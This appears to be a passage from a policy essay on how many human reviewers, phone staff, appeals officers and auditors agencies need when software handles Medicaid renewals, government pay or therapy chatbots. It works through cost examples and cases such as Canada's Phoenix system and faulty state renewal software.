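An agency may still make the cut, because claimants and patients bear most of this cost. Suppose each error costs the agency US$200 in rework and the claimant US$2,800 in debts, missed care and lost time. The agency saves US$2.4 million from the cut, spends US$480,000 reworking 2,400 errors and reports a net saving of US$1.92 million. Claimants lose US$6.72 million, which doesn't appear in the agency's accounts. If the errors are wrongful refusals, the agency also keeps the benefits it should have paid.

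The agency's own costs can also be easy to overlook. Eligible people who lose Medicaid often enrol again, which costs the state more than renewing their coverage, according to the Ford School's *Automatic Medicaid renewals increase coverage, reduce procedural denials*.

The example may overstate the benefit of full review because it assumes that the reviewed cases are chosen at random. If an agency can pick out the riskiest cases, so that the fifth it still reviews contains half the errors, 3,500 errors remain instead of 4,400, and the threshold rises to US$1,600. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly change 1% of the 95,000 correct decisions, full review adds 950 errors.

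### When more reviewers do not help

The result depends heavily on how good the reviewers are at catching errors. With the other figures unchanged, the example works out as follows.

| Share of errors a reviewer corrects | Uncaught with full review | Uncaught with one-fifth review | Cost per error above which the cut loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 4,200 | US$750 |
| 60% | 2,000 | 4,400 | US$1,000 |
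| 30% | 3,500 | 4,700 | US$2,000 |
| 10% | 4,500 | 4,900 | US$6,000 |
| 0% | 5,000 | 5,000 | The cut never loses money |

The bottom row describes a reviewer who repeats the system's mistake, like the Australian staff who averaged people's income by hand. Hiring a thousand more would not have prevented any false debts of that kind. Cigna's doctors, who had neither time nor records, were probably close to the bottom row too.

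An agency whose reviewers miss many errors may do better by reviewing fewer cases and spending longer on each. Suppose it can pay for 25,000 hours of review, enough to spend 15 minutes on each of 100,000 cases or 30 minutes on each of 50,000, and that the 100,000 cases contain 5,000 errors, spread evenly. If reviewers correct 20% of the errors in the cases they see at 15 minutes each and 60% at 30 minutes, they correct 1,000 errors under the first plan and 1,500 under the second. To choose between the plans, the agency has to measure how well its reviewers do at each speed.

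Fixing the system can reduce errors more than either. If the agency cuts the error rate from 5% to 2%, reviewing one-fifth of cases leaves 1,760 errors, fewer than reviewing every case left at the 5% rate.

### Keeping the old staff until the new system works

An agency can measure the system's errors before relying on it by running it alongside the old process and comparing the results. The agency has to do this while it still employs the people who know the old process.

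In 2016, Canada's government introduced Phoenix, a system for paying its own employees, which it expected to save about C$78 million in the first year. According to the Ottawa Business Journal, a consultants' report suggested that officials based many of their decisions on this figure. The government had decided to lay off hundreds of pay experts before the launch, and keeping them would have been expensive. Officials went ahead and never considered asking for more time or money. The consultants thought the layoffs should have come after Phoenix was introduced.

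An official who apologised to members of Parliament said the government had eliminated 700 pay positions and dropped or postponed parts of the testing and training (openparliament.ca). *Ten years after Phoenix*, an article by PIPSC, a union of federal professionals, puts the loss at about 1,200 pay advisers and reports that about 238,000 pay transactions were still outstanding in late 2025. The staff cuts were not the only cause. The Government of Canada (2026) accepts that Phoenix didn't fit the complex federal pay rules and that nobody completed thorough testing with real, complicated pay cases before the launch.

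BTW Media reports that the government plans to run the replacement, Dayforce, in parallel with the old system, but there are no results yet. According to the Government of Canada's audit *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system*, the planning phase alone is expected to last until June 2027.

An agency that runs two systems in parallel pays for both. Keeping 30 examiners for an extra six months would cost US$1.35 million at US$60 an hour. Parallel running can also fail if the agency tests only simple cases or if nobody has to act on the result. Australian officials found in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging rarely matched those calculated by hand, but they still went ahead with averaging.

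The finance ministry could prevent this by refusing to count the saving until an independent team has found an acceptable error rate in, say, two quarters running. It would keep paying for the old staff until then, and afterwards release the saving in stages. There is little record of a government doing this, but Glenn recommended something close to it in 2017, when he urged the department to evaluate its debt system thoroughly before using it more widely, and then to expand it in steps.

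The agency shouldn't be allowed to choose how accuracy is measured, because a minister who has already announced the saving will want the system to pass. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, looks about ten percentage points more accurate when it counts individual medical issues instead of whole claims.

### Letting software approve and people refuse

Software can do a lot of the work without ever turning anyone down. Medicaid does this on a large scale. People have to renew their coverage regularly, and states must first try to renew it from information they already hold, such as wage records (an "ex parte" renewal). If the data show that someone still qualifies, the state sends a letter confirming coverage. If not, the state asks for more information, and staff can then decide whether the person is eligible, as the National Association of Medicaid Directors explains.

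Staff also work on some of these automatic renewals. In the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *2025 Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment and Renewal Policies Survey* (2025), only 29 states reported that their systems completed more than half of them without staff involvement.

About 5.7 million people in Medicaid and the related children's insurance programme were due for renewal in May 2026, according to *May 2026* (2026), a set of monthly statistics from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees Medicaid.

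| Outcome in May 2026 | Share of people due for renewal |
|---|---|
| Renewed automatically | 48% |
| Renewed after returning a form | 20% |
| Lost coverage for procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form | 15% |
| Found ineligible from a form | 5% |
| Still waiting at the end of the month | 13% |

The automatic share ranged from 7% in one state to 82% in another, partly because of faults in the software. In 2023 a six-person team from the United States Digital Service, a federal technology unit, began touring states to look for these faults. One system multiplied quarterly income by 12 to get annual income, which tripled people's apparent income. Another denied children coverage because their parents were ineligible. Luke Farrell, who worked on the team, describes these errors in *Lessons from Pandemic Medicaid Automation for Work Requirements*.

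Farrell and four colleagues later compared four of the states with others. Automatic renewals rose by 21.6 percentage points more in the states that got help, total renewals rose by 7.7 points, and procedural losses fell by 8.3. Most people whom the software newly renewed would probably have returned the form anyway, so the main benefit to them was avoiding paperwork. Farrell was evaluating his own team's work, and states that started far behind had the most room to improve. But the study accounted for differences in policies and trends, and Farrell says some states improved within a month.

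In 2023, automatic approval software in 30 states was also ending people's coverage even though their state had information showing they still qualified. Nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, were due to get their coverage back, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023).

The other weakness is that Medicaid doesn't really leave refusals to people, because someone who never returns the form loses coverage without a decision on whether they qualify. By September 2024, a year and a half after states resumed renewals following the pandemic, about 25 million people had left Medicaid. Nearly 70% of them left for procedural reasons, according to *Health Characteristics of Adults Unable to Complete Medicaid Renewal*. Some had probably found other insurance or no longer qualified, but nobody knows how many.

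A state could require a staff member to examine each of these cases before coverage ends. There were about 850,000 nationally in May 2026. If staff spent 15 minutes on each case, checking the records and trying to phone the person, the country would need about 1,700 staff, costing roughly US$150 million a year. The state would also need a rule for people staff could not reach, perhaps keeping them covered for another month while it tried a different address.

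Software that only approves will also approve some people who don't qualify. When the Department of Veterans Affairs automated survivors' grants, at least 2% of the automated grants led to improper payments. For most benefits, a wrongful approval does less harm than a wrongful refusal, unless the agency later demands the money back. Staff should therefore check a sample of approvals too.

States will soon have many more cases that software can't approve. From January 2027, 41 states must renew the coverage of adults in Medicaid's expanded group every six months instead of every year (Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues, 2026, *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies*). Most of these adults will also have to show that they are working, studying or exempt. The law that requires these changes also sets a ten-year delay in enforcing a rule that would have given people at least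 30 days to answer a renewal request.

Nebraska, which started its Medicaid work requirement early, can confirm about 74% of people from data it already has, an official told Tradeoffs (*Meet the Man Launching Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early*, 2026). The rest have to send something in, and Galewitz (2026) reports in *It’s the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* that the early data strengthen fears about red tape. In November the federal government let other states wait until July 2027 before cutting anyone off. A state that accepts the delay could run its new checks for six months without acting on them, and phone a sample of the people the checks would have removed.

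### Paying for phones, appeals and review

States are already short of staff. In the typical state, the share of Medicaid renewals still unfinished at the end of the month rose from 4.3% in the second quarter of 2025 to 7.0% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *H.R. 1 Readiness Tracker Update* (2026). These cases wait until someone is free, and meanwhile the people affected phone to ask what is happening, which gives staff more work.

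A protected budget would keep money for reviewers, appeals and phone lines separate from the money an agency can cut. Minnesota plans to add money to a contingency fund for urgent needs at its human services department, StateScoop reports. The fund may help in a crisis, but the department doesn't have to spend it on checking decisions.

Experimental evidence suggests that phone staff prevent some losses of coverage. Myerson, Espeseth and Dague (2025), in *Navigating Medicaid*, tested reminder calls to people whose renewal was almost due. Everyone got written notices, and some also got a call about where to find help. The calls raised renewals by 1 percentage point and cut procedural refusals by 1.1 points. If each call takes five minutes of staff time at US$60 an hour, phoning 100,000 people costs US$500,000 and keeps about 1,000 more of them insured, or US$500 per additional person insured.

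Minimum staffing should rise with the number of cases. If a state fixes its minimum at 40 caseworkers and the law then doubles the number of renewals, each case gets half the time and the state still complies. If the rule counts posts instead of people, an agency can comply while leaving posts vacant. An agency can also meet a target for phone staff by borrowing people from its field offices, as Social Security did. The rule should set minutes per case and an answering time for calls, and the agency should publish both.

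### Finding errors that nobody reports

Reviewers usually see the cases that software flags as doubtful. If the software wrongly treats a case as routine, they may never open the file. An agency can find such errors by picking unflagged cases at random and investigating them from the beginning, including contacting the claimant.

The sample can be small. To estimate an error rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, an agency needs to audit about 1,800 cases, whether it decides 100,000 a year or a million. At two and a half hours per case, that takes three full-time auditors. The American unemployment insurance program already investigates samples of both payments and refusals. But audits can't find people who gave up before applying, and auditors who look only at the file will miss anything not recorded in it.

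An agency could also agree in advance to stop issuing automated refusals if too many appeals succeed. The closest real example is from 2023, when CMS told the 30 states with faulty software to pause procedural removals of the people affected unless the states could protect those who were eligible. CMS, the regulator, made that decision five months after renewals had restarted, and an automatic rule might have triggered the pause sooner.

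Appeals alone would be a poor trigger because Arkansas patients couldn't challenge the formula itself, and most people Michigan accused never appealed. A rule that counted only judges' rulings would also have missed the thousands of cases Michigan's agency withdrew from hearings.

Small numbers cause false alarms as well. If one appeal in five normally succeeds, an office that hears ten a month will, by chance, have four or more succeed in about one month in eight. It would be better to combine appeals with the random audits and to count every case the agency drops as a successful appeal. The suspension should stop only refusals and debts, so that people with sound claims still get paid.

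### Practice and union agreements

Reviewers need to keep deciding some cases without the software's recommendation. There is little sign that welfare agencies have tested this. The nearest evidence comes from the Japanese hospital where doctors who worked partly without AI kept their skill, though nobody designed that arrangement as practice. An agency might have reviewers decide one case in 20 unaided and then compare their decisions with the software's, which would also help measure errors. Managers will be tempted to cancel these practice cases whenever a backlog builds up, or to use only easy ones.

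A union agreement can protect staff when a law or a budget doesn't. The AI wording Kaiser accepted in Southern California is a start, but it sets no minimum number of clinicians. In New Zealand, the Public Service Association welcomes AI that makes its members more productive but objects that the government is cutting IT teams just when it needs them (*Stop using AI as an excuse to sack public servants, PSA warns*, 2026). The government hasn't agreed to the union's demand.

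An agreement would do more for claimants if it set the time per case and protected staff who overrule the software. It could still fail when it expires or if the union trades the staffing rule for higher pay. A union may also defend jobs that no longer help anyone, so the agreement should let the agency reduce staff when independent audits show that errors have stayed low.

### Staffing a welfare agency

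Imagine a state agency that handles 100,000 renewals a year. Its software approves 60,000 and can't refuse anyone, so caseworkers decide the other 40,000.

| Staff to keep | Work in a year | Hours | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 40,000 cases at one hour, plus 2,000 extra hours for unaided practice | 42,000 | 28 |
| Phone staff | 60,000 calls at 15 minutes | 15,000 | 10 |
| Appeals officers | 1,500 appeals at four hours | 6,000 | 4 |
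| Auditors | 1,800 random cases at two and a half hours | 4,500 | 3 |
| Technical staff | Checking the rules, the code and the supplier's changes | 3,000 | 2 |
| Total | | 70,500 | 47 |

These 47 people would cost US$4.23 million a year at US$60 an hour. An agency that used to have 80 staff could still save a lot, but it should let the other 33 go only after the parallel run. Ten phone staff may not be enough in the week after the letters go out, so the agency would need to spread the mailing over the month.

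The two technical staff are worth keeping, though they may seem the easiest to cut, because Farrell found that states often struggled to get their suppliers to correct errors even when staff had spotted them. When federal engineers were involved, some changes took days instead of months. Their unit no longer exists in that form, and Farrell wants states to hire their own engineers, partly with federal matching funds. The auditors should report to someone other than the manager who promised the saving.

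### Staffing a therapy service

The first formula works badly for emergencies, because someone has to be on duty even when nobody needs help. A year has 8,760 hours, so keeping one person available day and night takes six people who each work 1,500 hours. A service that wants two crisis clinicians on duty at all times needs 12, however few alerts they receive.

Users in the Therabot trial wrote about 260 messages each in eight weeks. Tessa's researchers reviewed roughly 870 user comments an hour, along with the replies, which is about four seconds per exchange. At those rates, a therapy chatbot with 10,000 users would need 13 people to read everything. Three people could instead read a random 5%, spending about 15 seconds on each exchange.

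The service would also need a clinical lead with the authority to switch the chatbot off or restore an earlier version, which NEDA needed after Tessa's upgrade. These 16 people would cost US$1.44 million a year, or US$12 per user per month. With 1,000 users, the crisis clinicians alone would cost US$90 per user per month. A small service would do better to pay for a share of an existing crisis team, under a contract that sets a response time.

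The service must also keep therapists with open appointments and clinicians who assess patients, or the crisis team will have nowhere to send people. The rule that software may approve but not refuse can work here too. The chatbot could book an assessment by itself, but a clinician would have to speak to a patient before the service sent them away with a self-help app. The service should keep its old phone line open while it tests the chatbot.

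### When the money would do more good elsewhere

Money that the agency spends on review can't go to benefits or treatment. A therapist who spends 1,500 hours reading transcripts could instead have given more than 180 patients eight one-hour sessions each.

The objection is right when a review is unlikely to correct anything, when the errors do little harm, or when reviewers have no power to change the result. If a system gets only 0.5% of cases wrong, reviewers correct 60% of the errors they see, and each review costs US$30, then each correction costs US$10,000. That is far too much to spend on a payment that arrives a week late. Checks can also cost more than the service itself. Farrell writes that Georgia has spent twice as much on administration and consultants as on health care since it added a work requirement to Medicaid.

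Money for review may do more good elsewhere, even when review is useful. In the examples above, reminder calls cost US$500 for each person they kept insured, while review cost US$1,000 for each error it corrected. An agency with those costs should pay for the calls first. But the calls help only people who would otherwise miss a deadline, not those whom the software has wrongly found ineligible.

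The case for moving money out of review is weakest where one missed error can kill someone, as in mental health triage, or where reviewers help the agency fix the system. Farrell's team asked caseworkers which errors they kept overriding by hand, and used the answers to find faults that affected thousands of people. A calculation that counts only the cases a reviewer corrects omits this benefit.

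The objection also holds only if the money reaches the service, as it would if Kaiser moved its triage clinicians to therapy instead of leaving their posts empty.
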